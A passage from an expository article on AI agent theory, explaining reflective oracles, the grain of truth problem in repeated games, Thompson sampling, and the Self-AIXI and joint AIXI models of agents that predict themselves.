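A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then return the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, which the third rule permits here, the program returns 1 exactly half of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

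An agent with two possible actions then needs to ask the oracle only one question. Let E be a program that returns 1 with probability (utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1)/2, where utilities lie between 0 and 1. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with a probability above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no.

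In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Call heads action 1, count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let s₁ and s₂ be the players' probabilities of choosing heads:

1. Player 1 wins with probability s₂ by choosing heads and 1 − s₂ by choosing tails. Player 1's program E therefore returns 1 with probability (s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1)/2 = s₂.
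2. By the same calculation, player 2's program returns 1 with probability 1 − s₁.
3. Suppose s₂ is 0.7. The oracle must then tell player 1 to choose heads, so s₁ is 1. Player 2's program now never returns 1, so the oracle must tell player 2 to choose tails. That makes s₂ zero, which contradicts the assumption.
4. Every other value of s₂ except 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, and s₁ must be 1/2 for the same reason. The oracle therefore answers both players at random, with equal probabilities.

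This is the game's standard solution, the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium corresponds to some oracle. Game theory usually describes the players separately from the world, but here each player is an ordinary part of the other's environment, and neither has to simulate the other.

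However, the oracle doesn't solve the copy dilemma that Yudkowsky posed in 2003. These agents follow causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. With the earlier payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the program that compares cooperating with defecting returns 1 with probability 3/8, whatever the copy does, so the oracle's answer leads both players to defect. Although each player can now reason about its copy without difficulty, it still gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated.

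### Agents among their own hypotheses

The next step was to give a learning agent an oracle. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved that players in a repeated game learn to play close to an equilibrium if each player's prior gives some probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth.

The condition is hard to meet. Suppose two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma consider only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is another of them, so each player's hypotheses include the other's strategy. If the players also consider "copy the other player's last move", the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

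Hutter listed the problem as an open question in 2009. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solved it by replacing AIXI's hypotheses with all environments that can be produced by a program that flips coins and consults a reflective oracle. Some of these programs never give an answer, and the oracle assigns their missing probability to one outcome or another. This makes the weighted mixture of all these environments one of them. An agent that believes in the mixture also needs only the oracle to find its best action, so it is no more powerful than the environments it considers. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that this holds even if the environment contains other learners of equal power.

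Leike and colleagues also showed that a computer can approximate one such oracle. At stage k, a search gives provisional answers to the first k questions, each a probability in steps of 2^−k. At stage 3, for example, each of the three questions has 9 possible answers, which makes 729 combinations. The search runs the relevant programs for k steps, checks the answers for consistency, and goes back and revises earlier answers if it can't extend them consistently. The answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell when they have.

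A grain of truth does not guarantee that an agent plays well. In one counterexample, two agents that each have a grain of truth play Matching Pennies without knowing the game. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always plays heads, so player 1 wins two rounds out of three. Player 1 could win every round by always playing heads, and player 2 could do better by playing tails. Neither changes its policy, because each has a dogmatic prior that favours the policy it already follows.

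The remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, with hypotheses weighted by their current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Agents that do this explore enough to approach an equilibrium, even in an unknown game.

This work answers one of the two complaints about AIXI, the one about missing hypotheses, because an agent of this kind can consider a world that contains a machine exactly like itself. But the formalism still treats each agent's strategy as a fixed rule that the environment cannot alter, so the robot from the first example would still open the cabinet at 2% even if it used a reflective oracle.

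### Agents that predict themselves

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, reported that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplied what was missing. Leike and Taylor co-wrote the correction. The new paper also covers agents with more than two actions.

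It goes further with Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt, Hutter and others had proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own future behaviour as well as about the world. For each future cycle, AIXI's formula takes the maximum over actions. Self-AIXI maximises only over the present action, and for later cycles it uses an average:

Σ{a} ζ(a | history) in place of max{a}

Here ζ is the agent's prediction of its own actions, learned from its past actions. Catt and colleagues had assumed that Self-AIXI's real behaviour was among the possibilities ζ covers. Wyeth and colleagues proved that reflective oracles make this true. The proof that Self-AIXI ends up behaving like AIXI still has gaps, including a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold for any combination of strategies and environments.

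Self-AIXI could in principle handle the cabinet. If it predicts that it will act at random after meeting the magnet, it will require a 67% chance of finding the tool. But it would have difficulty learning to predict this because, as Wyeth and Hutter note, its prior treats the agent and the environment as independent. If it watched a magnet scramble other robots, it would therefore learn a lot about robots, but it would not change the weights it gives to hypotheses about its own behaviour.

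In the same paper, Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct way to remove this independence. Their "joint AIXI" looks for programs that explain its actions and perceptions as a single sequence. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail but had not proved it.

Wyeth and Hutter found a failure in about the simplest environment there is, where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards falls towards zero. For example, if it gave the correct reward a probability of only 90% on a hundred occasions, those occasions alone would cut the probability of the whole run to about 0.00003. Under AIXI's own prior, that probability stays above a fixed positive number.

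The failure may not matter much in practice. The sequences that cause it are uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never choose one. Rescaling its probabilities so that they always add up to 1 also lets it learn every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. It is still unknown whether joint AIXI behaves well when it chooses its own actions.

Joint AIXI also treats its own action as evidence about the world it is in. In the copy dilemma, its decision to cooperate could therefore count as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Causal agents with a reflective oracle ignore this evidence. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) later combined this kind of evidential reasoning with reflective oracles.

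*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* starts from hypotheses about whole universes, each of which produces a stream of bits without taking an agent's actions as input. It describes two sets of these hypotheses, one based on reflective oracles and the other on a new kind of oracle. The paper must then explain how a stream of bits can represent several agents with different senses and abilities, and whether an agent that learns from these hypotheses is itself part of one.

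All the designs based on reflective oracles require the agents to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues found this hard to justify for separate players, though they suggested that members of a common culture might come close. The assumption is easier to justify for an agent that predicts itself, because the same machine makes the prediction and takes the action.

Wyeth and Hutter still called AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agents. Its one serious limitation, in their view, is that the agent has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would treat its own improvement. A machine that already computes everything it needs gains nothing from faster code, so it has little reason to rewrite itself. For the Gödel machine, rewriting itself was when its goal was most at risk and when Löb's theorem was an obstacle.
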